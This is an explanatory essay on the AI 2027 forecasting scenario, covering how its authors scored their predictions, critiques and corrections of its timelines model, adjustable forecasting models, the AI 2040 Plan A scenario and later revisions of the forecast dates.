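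The authors put other corrections much further down the page, with their explanation of the date for Agent-3's coding ability. In July 2025 they noted that changes to the forecast had pushed the median back by a year and a half. In December 2025 they noted that the original graph of AI's growing time horizon contained a mistake and that they had replaced it. Readers in the first eight months therefore saw a curve that the timelines model had not produced.

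### How the authors scored their predictions

By December 2026, the story's first five sections were about the past or the present. Lifland and Kokotajlo published their first scoring in February 2026, covering the predictions for 2025:

| Prediction | In the scenario | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software problems, by mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
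| Leading company's annualized revenue | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| Leading company reaches a valuation of $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| Leading American company's advantage over its rivals | 3 to 9 months | 0 to 2 months |

For the numerical predictions, they calculated a pace of progress, where 1 means that a quantity changed as fast as in the scenario and 0.5 means half as fast. In the scenario, the best score on SWE-bench Verified rose 13 points, from 72% to 85%. The actual best score rose 2.5 points, which by simple proportion is a pace of about 0.2.

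The AI Futures Project then combined the results into a headline figure of roughly 65%, which depends on how much weight each prediction gets. Seven of the 15 predictions were about compute, and most of those were on pace, so the authors averaged within categories first to keep compute from dominating. This gave between 58% and 66%. Weighting all 15 predictions equally would have given a mean of 75% or a median of 84%. The authors' choice was reasonable because they are mainly unsure what AI will be able to do with a given amount of compute, but a reader who sees only "65%" won't know that the same data could give 84%.

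In the scenario, AI goes from automating coding to superintelligence over the course of 2027, or about 21 to 32 months after publication. At 65% of the scenario's pace, this period would start 32 months after publication, in late 2027, and end at 49 months, in mid-2029. The authors expected growth in training compute and research staff to slow, and after adjusting for this they got mid-2028 to mid-2030. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (April 2026) repeated the 65% figure and concluded that at this pace an Automated Coder would arrive in 2028.

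Two of the measures behind the score had problems. One was the time horizon at 80% success. It was growing at 1.04 times the pace of a typical path from the original timelines model, but at only 0.66 times the pace in the faulty graph that the site had displayed. A reader who had saved that graph in April 2025 would have concluded that AI was progressing about a third more slowly than forecast, when it was progressing slightly faster than the forecast the graph should have shown.

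The other was how much AI speeds up research on AI software. The authors had since lowered their estimate for early 2025, and their new estimate for the end of the year was about the same as their old one for the beginning. The scoring therefore showed very little progress, even though their revised estimates rose during the year. The low score is partly due to this correction to the scenario's starting point, so using it to project future speed makes AI progress look slower than it was.

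In August 2026, the authors raised their estimate of overall progress from 65% to between 70% and 90% of the scenario's pace. Coding agents had improved faster than the authors expected early in the year, but they had also changed what they counted. They dropped the benchmark predictions for mid-2025 and the compute predictions for late 2025, which they considered old, and split the research speed-up into separate estimates for public and internal AI systems. They left out the computing budget of DeepCent, the scenario's leading Chinese company, because they had too little data. One dropped benchmark, SWE-bench Verified, had been far behind pace, so removing it probably raised the average. The increase therefore doesn't measure acceleration alone.

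Kokotajlo used 75% as a central figure and calculated that an Automated Coder would arrive in mid-2027. By the same arithmetic as before, a pace of 70% would put the start of the takeoff in about October 2027, and a pace of 90% in about March. So the choice of metrics and averages can move the date by half a year or more, even among people who agree about AI itself.

The authors also reviewed the story's text and judged most of its 2025 descriptions to be on track. Some were easy to get right. For example, the authors admit that a long passage on how companies train a model to follow written rules was already true when they published it. Others were too vague to score strictly, such as the claim that companies would find ways to use AI agents despite their unreliability. Outsiders might have graded these more harshly.

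The story was most wrong about China. In the section for mid-2026, "China Wakes Up", the Chinese government brings the country's AI research under national control and starts to concentrate its chips at a huge site beside a nuclear power plant. By August the authors had seen no sign of this, and they thought they would probably have heard if it had happened. Some of the background figures held up better. The scenario put Chinese models about six months behind the best American ones, and a comparison using the ECI put the gap at about four. The authors still thought 12% was a reasonable estimate of China's share of the world's AI computing power.

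The pace of 70% to 90% doesn't include the missing Chinese project, because a pace can't be calculated for an event that hasn't happened. The same applies to much of the plot. If governments or companies make different decisions from those in the story, moving its events to later dates won't make the forecast accurate.

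## Criticism of AI 2027 and scenario sites that show other futures

The most detailed criticism of AI 2027 is about the model behind its forecast date. In June 2025 titotal, a computational physicist, published a critique of the timelines supplement that was almost as long as the supplement. The AI Futures Project replied briefly at the time and fully in December. Its *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines model* rejected most of the critique but admitted several mistakes. Together, titotal and another critic, Peter Johnson, found enough problems to move the median date from one of the model's two methods back by more than two years.

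### A curve that reaches infinity

The simpler of the two methods extends METR's trend in time horizons until AI can handle the longest coding projects. It starts in March 2025, with a time horizon of 15 minutes at 80% success and a doubling time of 4.5 months. Lifland and Jurkovic did not know whether the doubling time would stay the same, so they simulated three kinds of growth, chosen at random. Lifland put the chances at 45% for steady exponential growth, 45% for "superexponential" growth, in which each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before, and 10% for growth that slows down.

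A shrinking doubling time has a drastic consequence. Suppose the first doubling takes 4 months. The next takes 3.6 months and the one after that 3.24, so the time needed for n doublings is:

4 + 4 × 0.9 + 4 × 0.9² + … = 40 × (1 − 0.9ⁿ) months

As n grows, 0.9ⁿ shrinks towards zero and the total approaches 40 months without passing it. So infinitely many doublings fit into 40 months.

| Doublings | Time horizon, starting from 15 minutes | Time if each doubling is 10% shorter | Time if every doubling takes 4 months |
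|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 8 hours | 16 months | 20 months |
| 10 | 256 hours | 26 months | 40 months |
| 20 | 131 working years | 35 months | 80 months |
| 50 | 140 billion working years | 39.8 months | 200 months |
| Infinitely many | Infinite | 40 months | Never |

With the model's own first doubling time of 4.5 months, the limit is 45 months, reached in December 2028. The formula has no meaning after that date, and when titotal entered 2030, it returned a complex number.

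The starting time horizon does not affect the limit. The AI Futures Project summarised Johnson's version of this objection as saying that even "a sloth with an abacus" would become AGI within a few years. Lifland's central requirement for a superhuman coder is a ten-year horizon. If AI had started at 15 nanoseconds instead of 15 minutes, about 36 doublings further back, it would reach that horizon 12 years later with steady 4-month doublings, but only 7 months later with shrinking doublings. The full simulation was more sensitive to the starting point than the shrinking-doublings curve alone. When Johnson ran it from 15 nanoseconds, the most likely date stayed in 2026, but the median moved to 2035 because more than half of the runs used the other kinds of growth.

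The forecasters reply to the sloth objection that nobody should change the starting point without also changing the doubling time. They think a doubling is harder when AI is less capable, so a much weaker AI should start with a much longer doubling time. If the curve has to pass through 15 minutes with a 4-month doubling time, an AI that starts at 15 nanoseconds needs about 140 years to reach 15 minutes.

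It doesn't justify the 10% figure, which matters far more. The limit in the example would be 80 months if each doubling took 5% less time than the last, and 27 months if each took 15% less. The authors say they spent little time comparing formulas before publication and used a simple one. Their original simulation fixed the figure at 10%. In May 2025, Lifland began letting it vary, which moved the median by only a month, probably because faster and slower runs offset each other.

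### Reasons to expect faster growth

AI 2027's main argument for superexponential growth is that an AI that beats people at tasks of every length would have an infinite time horizon, which steady doubling never reaches. If such an AI ever exists, growth must have been faster than exponential at some point. AI 2027 also argues that long projects depend mostly on general skills, such as planning and noticing mistakes. An AI that can manage a 1,000-year project therefore has most of what it needs for a 2,000-year one, while going from one minute to two may take new specialised knowledge.

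The original supplement mentioned infinite horizons only in a footnote and expressed doubt about how much they proved about the period in question. By December 2025 its authors were more confident and thought they should have given superexponential growth more than a 45% chance.

Neither argument shows when the acceleration should begin. Lifland tested the formula against his intuitions as a programmer. When he compared steps measured in hours with steps measured in weeks, his intuitions suggested that each doubling is about 7% easier than the last. When he compared weeks with years, they suggested about 30%. By these estimates, the formula's constant 10% is too high for short tasks and too low for long ones. He kept the formula because he found no better one that was as simple.

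The data could not settle the matter either. METR had tested only 11 models, and titotal fitted two curves to the results about equally well. One reaches an infinite time horizon by 2030, while the other reaches a few months. The authors liked this part of the critique and wrote that it would have suited their own blog.

Newer results do not show which curve is right. By May 2026, 14 months after the model's starting date, steady doubling every 4.5 months would have given a horizon of 2.2 hours at 80% success, and the superexponential curve, in which each doubling takes less time than the last, would have given 2.9 hours. (Both figures leave out any effect of AI on the speed of research.) The best model by then had reached 3.1 hours, which is closer to the superexponential curve, but steady doubling every 3.9 months would fit just as well. By the end of 2028, the 4.5-month curve would be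 at 256 hours and the superexponential curve would be at infinity.

### A mistake in the code

The simulation also sped up progress as AI took over more of the research. It applied this speedup to every kind of growth, so even the runs described as exponential grew faster than exponentially. The authors have since added a note saying so.

By running the speed-up formula backwards, titotal found that it implied early AI tools had slowed AI research in 2022 by about 40%, to 0.6 times its speed without AI. Jurkovic, however, had estimated in the supplement that such tools made algorithmic progress 3% to 30% faster.

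The cause was a small error. In Lifland's central case, research runs 1.1 times as fast with AI at the start and 8.5 times as fast once a superhuman coder exists. For the halfway point, he meant to average only the gains, 0.1 and 7.5, using a geometric mean. The code averaged the whole multipliers:

- in the code: √(1.1 × 8.5) = 3.06
- as intended: 1 + √(0.1 × 7.5) = 1.87

Halfway to the superhuman coder, simulated research was running more than 60% faster than Lifland intended. Correcting the error delayed the median forecast by nine months. After the correction, the superexponential curve matched METR's older data well, and the exponential curve matched the earliest results worse than before. The authors called the superexponential curve's good match partly luck, because they had not tested the model on past data before publishing it.

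Johnson's comments had already led to larger changes, mainly a better treatment of diminishing returns in software research.

| Time horizon method, with Lifland's inputs | Median date for a superhuman coder |
|---|---|
| Original, April 2025 | August 2027 |
| After Johnson's comments, May 2025 | February 2029 |
| After the correction of titotal's nine-month error | November 2029 |

Over the three versions, the chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to about 30%, which the authors point out is still a serious possibility. Lifland's overall forecast was less sensitive to these changes because he had put his median at 2030 from the start to allow for factors outside the model.

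Kokotajlo has explained that he first chose 2027 as the story's date using his own judgment and a crude early version of the model, rather than the published one. The team then developed the story and the supplement side by side. The published model served mostly as a check, so the corrections matter most to readers who took it as independent confirmation of the date. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), which has since replaced it, put full automation of coding about three to five years later than the old model did.

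### Charts that did not match the simulation

Two of titotal's complaints are about presentation. The graph shown with the story's date for the superhuman coder was labeled as showing each doubling getting 15% easier, but the model used 10%. Lifland confirmed that the curve did not come from the model and was meant to give a rough idea of it. The graph also put the newest AI system at 30 minutes instead of 15 and left out GPT-2 and GPT-3, though including them would have made the fit look worse. Alexander and Kokotajlo had shared versions of the graph with new test results as weak evidence for the forecast.

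The authors apologised and explained that Lifland had run out of time to draw a real path from the model. They later found that a coding error had distorted even the simplified curve. They note in their defence that the curve they showed understated how well the new results fitted the model.

The other complaint concerns the supplement's more complex method, which the authors preferred. It starts with the date when AI will match the best people on RE-Bench, a set of research engineering tasks. A chart shows an S-shaped curve through past scores that reaches this level in 2026, but the simulation never used that curve. It drew dates from ranges the forecasters had chosen themselves, and Lifland's ran from September 2025 to January 2031. At first titotal claimed that the authors had left these ranges out of the supplement, then retracted this because they are in a table there. The authors agreed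 that they should have explained the adjustment more clearly.

The curve also needed a maximum score, and AI 2027 used a guess of 2.0. It reported that changing the maximum made little difference, but it had tested only values near 2.0, which were all above the required score of 1.5. With a maximum of 1.4, AI would never reach that score. The site has since added the words "within this range" to its claim.

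### Whether the forecast is scientific

More broadly, Ali Farhadi, the chief executive of the Allen Institute for AI, doubted that the forecast was based on scientific evidence. Parts of it are, since METR's test results are real data and anyone can run the code. But the forecast is closer to organised judgment than to a scientific result, because the model also depends on the time horizon at which AI becomes a superhuman coder, which nobody has measured. Lifland's 80% range for it ran from one month to 1,200 years.

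The AI 2027 team accepts much of this criticism. They write that they never claimed to have the kind of evidence that physics has, and that the alternative to a flawed model is guessing without any model. Lifland gives the example of someone deciding whether to go to law school. The cost of law school comes early and the benefits are spread over a career, so the decision depends on when AI might take over legal work, even if that person never thinks about AI.

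The better response to such uncertainty, titotal argues, is to choose plans that work in many possible futures, and nobody should make life decisions based on weak models. The AI 2027 authors also favour robust plans, as long as the futures considered include a very early AGI. The two sides still disagree about how much weight to give that case, and the model cannot settle the question because its results depend so heavily on its authors' judgment.

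### Slow adoption and bottlenecks

In the essay *AI as Normal Technology*, Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI will change the economy over decades, as electricity did. New methods can spread through research quickly, but companies, hospitals and courts have to reorganise their work before they benefit, and they can do that only as fast as people adapt.

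The AI Futures Project, which wrote AI 2027, has answered a related argument from the policy writer Anton Leicht. He expects progress to slow as AI becomes more important, because start-ups turn into cautious corporations, customers use up computing power that research needs, and the public pushes back. The AI Futures Project agrees that these effects are real, but in its scenario the decisive progress takes about a year and happens inside one company, before most of the economy has adopted the technology. Leicht counters that investors will pay for ever larger data centres only if they see AI succeeding widely. The AI Futures Project thinks private demonstrations would persuade investors to keep paying for a year.

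Slow adoption is a strong objection to the economic details of AI 2027 but a weaker one to its central claim, which depends on AI speeding up AI research. Steve Newman, a software entrepreneur, challenged that claim. AI 2027 estimated that superintelligence would take about a hundred years without help from AI and about one year with it, which Newman calculated would require a 250-times speed-up. He argued that nearly every part of the work would have to speed up by about that much. If 5% of the work stayed at its old speed, the whole could go at most 20 times faster and would still take at least five years.

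The authors endorsed a reply by the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt. He argues that once AI is better than the best people at every research task, no step has to wait for a human. He concedes that a shortage of computing power could still limit experiments. But he guesses that much better choices of experiment could make the same computing power more than a hundred times as useful, which far exceeds any observed difference between researchers.

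### The reader's place in the story

The story also gives its readers nothing to do. Company executives, officials and AI systems make every important decision, while the public appears in approval ratings and a protest. Visitors choose between the endings, but in the story only a committee of ten could make that choice. The AI Futures Project partly makes up for this on the project's "About" page, where it recommends a course and several fellowships and offers a four-hour tabletop exercise for 8 to 14 people.

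An early reader objected in *Comments on AI 2027* that the title could undermine the project. If the authors' median dates are right, 2027 will pass without a superhuman coder, and the warning will look false just before people need it. One of the authors replied that 2027 was roughly the forecasters' mode, or most likely year, which defends the title's accuracy but does not remove the risk.

### Payments, bets and what visitors can see

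The AI 2027 team pays for criticism. Besides the $100 for an error and $2,500 for a good alternative scenario, it offers at least $250 to anyone who changes the team's mind about an important forecast. It paid titotal and Johnson $500 each. The team also offered bets, and Diego Basch bet $100 at even odds that no superhuman coder would exist by the end of 2028. Jan Kulveit bet $800 against the team's $100 that AI 2027 would turn out less accurate than Kokotajlo's 2021 scenario. At those odds, the team should accept if it thinks its chance of winning is more than one in nine.

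The payments led to corrections, but the authors decide what counts as an error. They are more likely to pay for a bug, which anyone can check, than for an objection that the whole method is unsuitable. Critics who object to the method can also respond through the prize for alternative scenarios. For example, titotal wrote a scenario called "Slopworld", but did not present it as a forecast.

Some pages of the AI 2027 site show more of the dispute than others. In the foreword to the story, the AI Futures Project encourages readers to "debate and counter this scenario" but does not describe any critic's argument. The timelines supplement shows much more. Since December 2025 it has included a disclaimer that the forecast "relies substantially on intuitive judgment", a worked explanation of the nine-month error and a note that one of its original arguments was mistaken. It thanks Johnson by name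 but not titotal. The table of updated results still gives February 2029 for the time horizon method, so a visitor has to find the explanation of the error and add the nine months. The authors' replies to Leicht, Newman and most other critics are on a separate blog.

### Five scenarios with ten endings

Both endings of AI 2027 include fast progress, one dominant American company and a stolen model, so the site offers no alternative scenario to a reader who doubts any one of these.

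*The future of AI*, from the Brussels think tank Centre for Future Generations, presents five scenarios, ranging from a new "AI winter", when progress stalls, to an intelligence explosion. They differ in whether progress is fast or gradual and whether a few developers or many control it. These two variables give only four combinations, so at least one scenario must also differ in some other way. Each scenario lists its assumptions and has two endings.

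The Centre for Future Generations also had a different purpose. It chose its scenarios partly to be diverse and thought-provoking, so that policymakers can "stress-test" a policy by asking how it would work in each. The centre wrote them using a systematic procedure, its staff's judgment and structured feedback from outside experts. It also consulted the AI 2027 team informally, so the two projects are not completely independent.

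Readers can disagree with a forecast more easily when its assumptions are listed. Someone who rejects the speed of AI 2027 has to work out which later events depend on it, while a reader of the five scenarios can turn to one with gradual progress and see what else changes. But the scenarios are less detailed, because a team that divides its effort among ten endings can't work out each one month by month, and broad descriptions are harder to score for accuracy afterwards.

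### AI 2040 is a recommendation

The AI Futures Project followed *AI 2027* with a second large scenario, *AI 2040: Plan A*, in July 2026. The project describes it as "a recommendation, not a prediction". In the story, the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence, which would otherwise have arrived in 2030, until 2040, so the year in the title is a target, not a revised forecast.

According to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, a summary by 80,000 Hours, the two countries agree to ban runaway intelligence explosions, with checks that both sides comply. They use the extra decade to learn how to control AI and to spread its benefits. Axios' *First look* (2026) adds that AI companies have to be more transparent and that power is spread among more companies and countries. Life still changes enormously, with only 8% of Americans in paid jobs by the mid-2030s.

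Even the numbers in a recommendation need checking. A reader noticed that a footnote had world output growing by "200x orders of magnitude" during the 2030s, which literally means multiplying it by a 1 followed by 200 zeros. The intended figure was evidently 200 times, which is still about 70% growth a year for ten years.

Plan A is a recommendation, not a forecast, so it may still be good advice even if governments ignore it. In a passage TheZvi quotes in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, Kokotajlo says that it is worth recommending what would be good even to an audience that probably won't listen. But the plan still depends on a forecast, and the most prominent objection in the same collection is that superintelligence is not close. If that is right, governments would accept the downsides of a slowdown for nothing.

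Other readers doubted the plan's politics. One commented under the announcement that the plan seems to assume political leaders will have accepted the AI safety community's view of the race with China by 2028. The same reader thought it left out the possibility that the American government takes over the AI companies. Another, in the *AI 2040 Plan A thread*, couldn't easily see who such scenarios are for, since policymakers would find much of the content too strange to be persuasive. The announcement calls the plan "plausible enough to aim for" without giving a probability. Kokotajlo has an estimate of how likely policymakers are to adopt the plan, and according to Lawfare's *Scaling Laws* he has already changed that estimate.

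### Several futures without probabilities

A set of scenarios can include events that a single most likely story has to leave out. In the first alternative to AI 2027, by a writer called Yitzi, a stock market crash, a conflict over Taiwan and public protests together delay the intelligence explosion into the next decade. AI 2027's authors responded with a hypothetical in which three such shocks each have a 30% chance. None belongs in the most likely story, because each will probably not happen. But if the shocks are independent, the chance that at least one happens is 1 − 0.7³, or about 66%. A reader who sees only the most likely story will therefore expect a smoother course of events than its authors do.

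Without probabilities, though, readers have to supply their own weights, and with a list of five they may give each scenario a one-in-five chance. That would be a mistake when the scenarios were chosen partly for their diversity, because unusual futures then take up more of the list than their likelihood justifies.

Without probabilities for the scenarios, a stress test is also less useful for choosing policies. Suppose a safety measure costs €1 billion and prevents a loss of €20 billion, but only if progress is fast and a few companies control it. On average, the measure pays for itself if that future has more than a 5% chance. A government can use the scenarios to see where the measure would help, but it also needs the probability to know whether to buy it. The strongest case for leaving out probabilities is that a government can adopt a measure that works well in all five scenarios without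 knowing how likely each one is.

Probabilities are more useful for the few assumptions that separate the scenarios than for each complete story, since no detailed story is likely to come true in full. If a site gives a 40% chance of fast progress and a 60% chance that a few developers will dominate, multiplying the two gives 24% for both, but only if speed has no effect on concentration. Fast progress would probably help the top developers extend their lead, so a site that gives probabilities would need two figures for concentration, one for fast progress and one for gradual progress.

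## Forecasting models that visitors can adjust

Adjustable forecasting models let visitors change an assumption and see how the predicted dates move. AI 2027 doesn't allow this, though its visitors can choose an ending. Epoch AI built two early examples of adjustable models in 2023. One, the takeoff-speeds playground, runs a model that Tom Davidson developed while at Open Philanthropy. The model divides AI research into many tasks, and visitors choose how much computation it would take to automate all of them and how much less it would take to automate the first 20%. With Davidson's own settings, the model predicted human-level AI in 2040. Compute and algorithms have since improved faster than he assumed, and with updated figures it predicts the late 2020s or early 2030s.

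Epoch AI's Direct Approach model estimates how much training compute a language model would need to write long documents that are indistinguishable from a person's. It bases this estimate on the relationship between training compute and how well language models predict text. Visitors can adjust how fast spending grows and how fast algorithms improve.

### How the AI Futures Model works

The AI Futures Project released an adjustable model, the AI Futures Model, in December 2025. It simulates a leading AI company that uses its AI to build better AI. The company's best AI so far does part of the coding, so its human researchers can run more experiments, up to the limit of their computing power. The experiments lead to better algorithms, with diminishing returns because researchers find the easiest ideas first. Better algorithms make the next AI more capable, and that AI takes over more of the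 coding.

The model measures capability in effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by the gains from better algorithms. If new algorithms halve the compute needed for a given capability, a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP counts as 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

The simulation has three stages. In the first, AI takes over coding, until the company has an Automated Coder (AC).

In the second stage, AI takes over research judgement, or "research taste": choosing directions, selecting experiments and learning from the results. This stage ends with a Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR), which makes even the best human researchers unnecessary. It is short if AI already has good judgement when the AC arrives and that judgement improves quickly. It is longer if experiments have to wait for chips, because faster coding then helps little.

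In the third stage AI does all the research, and the outcome depends on whether each improvement arrives sooner than the last. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that every doubling of capability takes 1.5 times as much research effort as the one before. If each doubling also makes the AI's research 1.8 times as productive, the next doubling takes 1.5 ÷ 1.8 = 0.83 times as long, and progress accelerates. If it makes research only 1.3 times as productive, the next doubling takes 1.15 times as long, and progress slows until the company gets more chips. In some simulations AI reaches superintelligence within months of the SAR, while in others the acceleration fades.

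The website can show one run with every input at its median, or the spread of many runs with inputs drawn at random. These two methods can give noticeably different dates. For example, if a milestone needs two independent advances, each with an even chance of arriving within three years, the run at the medians reaches it in three years. Only a quarter of the random runs have both advances by then, so their median date for the milestone is later.

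### Three ways to date the Automated Coder

The first version of the model used METR's time horizons to predict when the AC would arrive. A forecaster guessed how long a task an AC could handle and how quickly horizons were doubling, and the model calculated the effective compute needed to reach the required horizon. The guess about that horizon is hard to defend. In December 2025, Kokotajlo's median was three years of human work at 80% success, but he cut it to one year by April 2026 because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* expresses uncertainty about whether any finite horizon would be the right one.

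Another problem is that the horizons are measured on benchmark tasks, not real work. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared horizons inferred from benchmark scores with OpenAI's and Google's data on AI use inside the companies. At 80% success, the benchmark horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times as long as Google's. A factor of 33 is about five doublings, so if an AC needs a one-year horizon on real work instead of benchmark tasks, it would arrive about 20 months later with a doubling time of four months. The delay would be longer if the gap keeps growing, as Naam found it did between June and October.

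In August 2026 the authors added two other methods. One uses the revenue of the leading AI company, which has risen tenfold for every 15 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index. The forecaster guesses what the company will earn when it first has an AC, and the model converts that revenue into a capability level. Revenue is easy to observe, but it also depends on profit margins and on how many chips a company reserves for customers. Anthropic's annualized revenue had grown tenfold a year for several years, but the authors expected growth to slow and used a median of five to seven times a year.

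The other new method, which the authors like best, uses coding uplift, meaning how much AI speeds up programmers. They have a better idea of the uplift an AC would provide than of its time horizon or its owner's revenue. Uplift also probably grows at a steadier exponential rate than time horizons do, but it is hard to measure. Each author weights the three methods, and the model combines the results using those weights.

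### A forecast from three numbers

The authors also published a simplified version of the uplift method that fits on one line. An uplift of 1 means that AI makes no difference, so the quantity that grows is the uplift minus 1. If it doubles at a steady rate, the wait for an AC is:

months = doubling time × log₂[(uplift at AC − 1) ÷ (uplift now − 1)]

In August 2026 Kokotajlo's medians were an uplift of 2 at present, a doubling time of five months and an uplift of 20 for an AC. The gain therefore has to rise from 1 to 19, which takes log₂ 19 = 4.25 doublings, or about 21 months. This gives May 2028. A visitor who changes one number at a time gets quite different dates:

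| Uplift now | Doubling time | Uplift at AC | Wait | Arrival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2× | 5 months | 20× | 21 months | May 2028 |
| 1.04× | 5 months | 20× | 44 months | April 2030 |
| 1.2× | 5 months | 20× | 33 months | May 2029 |
| 4× | 5 months | 20× | 13 months | September 2027 |
| 2× | 3.5 months | 20× | 15 months | November 2027 |
| 2× | 5 months | 32× | 25 months | September 2028 |

The uplift required for an AC affects the date least, though it sounds like the most speculative input. Raising it from 20 to 32, the full model's median, adds less than four months. The present uplift matters much more, especially when it is small. Changing it from 1.04 to 1.08, a difference an employer would hardly notice, moves the date by one doubling time, or five months.

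The evidence on current uplift is poor. A METR study found an uplift of 1.04 to 1.2, but METR thinks this is too low because people who expected AI to help them were less willing to take part. The average answer in an internal Anthropic survey in April 2026 was 4. Kokotajlo settled on 2 after weighing these and other estimates.

The five-month doubling time also relies partly on Anthropic's surveys. Reported uplift rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months, so the gain above 1 grew twelvefold, from 0.25 to 3. That is 3.6 doublings, or about one every two months. The later survey covered Mythos Preview, a model well above Anthropic's long-term trend, and correcting for this lengthens the doubling time to about 3.5 months. Kokotajlo chose five months because two researchers he respects thought growth was slower.

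Exaggeration in the surveys affects the present uplift and the doubling time differently. If staff always report twice the real gain, the real gain rose from 0.125 to 1.5. That is still a twelvefold increase, so the doubling time is right, but the present uplift is too high, and correcting it adds one doubling. If staff have started to exaggerate more as AI has become more impressive, the doubling time is wrong too.

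Students can also run the formula backwards, since settings that produce a reasonable forecast may imply impossible values for earlier years. An uplift of 2 with a five-month doubling time implies an uplift of about 1.19 a year earlier, while an uplift of 4 with a 3.5-month doubling time implies about 1.28. Students can then look for evidence of how much AI helped programmers at that time.

In the full model, AI speeds up the research that produces better AI, and the gain in coding speed grows faster as automation nears completion. These effects probably explain much of the six-month difference between the one-line formula's estimate and Kokotajlo's overall median of November 2027.

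### What the sliders leave out

Sliders let visitors change the numbers in a model's formulas but not the formulas themselves. When the AI Futures Project replaced its April 2025 model, its forecast dates moved later, and the authors said their views had changed more because of better modelling than because of new evidence. A user of the old model could have tried every combination of inputs without learning that its treatment of AI-assisted research needed replacing.

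The new model also had two faults that visitors could not have found by changing the website's settings. In its simulated takeoffs, better algorithms improved the AI immediately, although a real company would first have to train a new model with them. In August 2026 the authors added the training time, which made takeoff somewhat slower. They also removed an approximation that would have made some dates too early because it treated current progress as if humans were doing all the research.

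The forecasters adjust the model's results to allow for faults they haven't found. Brendan Halstead, who joined the forecast in August, got a 70% chance of an AC by January 2030 and nearly 90% by January 2035 from his own inputs. He thought this was too confident and lowered the figures to 60% and 80%. His reasons included rough input data and the possibility that unreliable or misaligned AI will hold back automation. Lowering the 2035 figure roughly doubles the chance that an AC arrives after 2034 or never.

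A visitor who copies all of Lifland's settings will not get Lifland's forecast, because he adjusts the model's results. In January 2026, his overall median for an AC was about a year and a half later than the model's. His median for Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI), meaning AI that matches top experts at virtually every cognitive task, was a year and a half earlier than the model's. According to the AI Futures Project, the TED-AI date is earlier because the model leaves out the automation of chip design and of the wider economy.

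### How a default setting reached the newspapers

When the AI Futures Model went online, its opening page showed the date produced by Lifland's median inputs, with a note at the top left to explain this. Newspapers covered the model within weeks, and most presented the date as the view of Kokotajlo, the better-known author.

The AI Futures Project listed three kinds of error in the coverage. The *Guardian*, *Inc* and the *Daily Mirror* implied that the team had once been confident that a milestone such as AGI would arrive in 2027. The *Guardian*, the *Independent*, the *Washington Post* and the *Daily Mirror* compared the old modal forecast with the new model's output at median inputs, and also mistook Lifland's settings for Kokotajlo's. The *Washington Post* also compared the old modal forecast with new medians that Kokotajlo himself had posted.

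The second and third errors both exaggerated the delay, because the old mode was earlier than either man's old median and Lifland's dates were later than Kokotajlo's. The team wrote to the publications' contact addresses and got one reply, which denied any mistake.

Nine months later, the delay was still being exaggerated. Voss (2026) wrote in *Former OpenAI Researcher Pushes AGI Back to 2034* that Kokotajlo had moved his median from 2027 to 2034 in January, a delay of seven years instead of the actual two to three. By the time the article appeared in October 2026, Kokotajlo had also moved his forecast earlier twice.

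The newspapers could have read the note, but the team had made the mistake easy to make. Visitors to a forecasting site expect to see its forecast, and few check whose inputs produced it. The team has since made Kokotajlo's inputs the default, which removes the confusion about names but means that casual visitors see the earliest of the authors' forecasts first. The chart at the top of the August update avoids both problems by showing all three authors' curves together, and it would make a better opening page.

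### The revised forecasts

The authors have revised their dates many times, for more than one milestone. For TED-AI, which they treat as their definition of AGI, the medians were:

| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| July–August 2025 | End of 2029 | 2033 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |
| April 2026 | About mid-2029 | About mid-2033 |

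Lifland's move to 2033 followed the corrections to the original timelines model and evidence that AI tools could slow programmers down. His move to 2035 came from early results of the new model. In April 2026 the AI Futures Project reported only that the TED-AI medians had shifted earlier by about a year and a half, so the last row is approximate.

The medians for an AC are naturally earlier, because automating coding is only part of what a TED-AI can do:

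| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo | Halstead | Lifland |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2026 | Late 2029 | – | Early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Mid-2028 | – | Mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2029 | January 2030 |

Kokotajlo's median forecast for AGI shifted later by about a year between April 2025 and April 2026. A reader might miss this change by comparing his April 2025 forecast of 2028 for AGI with his April 2026 forecast of mid-2028 for an AC.

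Much of the change between January and April came from two inputs. Kokotajlo shortened his estimate of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4 and lowered the required horizon from three years to one. A student can check the effect on paper, starting from a one-hour horizon and counting 2,000 working hours in a year. A three-year horizon is 12.6 doublings away, which takes 69 months at the old doubling time. A one-year horizon is 11 doublings away, which takes 44 months at the new one. The difference is 25 months, but Kokotajlo's median moved by about 18 because the full model's growth isn't steady.

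In August, Kokotajlo's and Lifland's median forecasts for an AC were about two years apart, but the late ends of their 80% ranges were forty years apart. Kokotajlo's range ran from January 2027 to April 2030, and Lifland's from June 2027 to October 2070. Lifland has called their continuing disagreement "somewhat concerning".

The project's own site also still links to old forecasts. After *AI 2040* launched in July 2026, the "latest forecasts" link in the foreword to *AI 2027* still led to the January set (AI Futures Project), in which Kokotajlo's AC median was at least a year later than in his updated forecast.

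### Back to 2027

In November 2026, METR estimated that Anthropic's AI was progressing about twice as fast as it had historically, and guessed that AI itself caused about 80% of the acceleration. Five days later, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) moved their forecasts much earlier in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. All of them now expected a SAR in 2027, and they put the chance of a TED-AI before 2028 at 35% to 65%. In August, even Kokotajlo had given a SAR only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029.

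They calculated that AI was progressing 1.7 times as fast as it otherwise would have. METR's central figure was 1.9 times the historical pace, and 80% of the extra 0.9 is 0.72, which makes the total about 1.7. In August, the chance of reaching this speed by November was less than 4% in Kokotajlo's version of the model, the most aggressive of the three. In the model's reproduction of the events of AI 2027, progress reached that speed only around April 2027, according to 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), a Chinese news report on the update.

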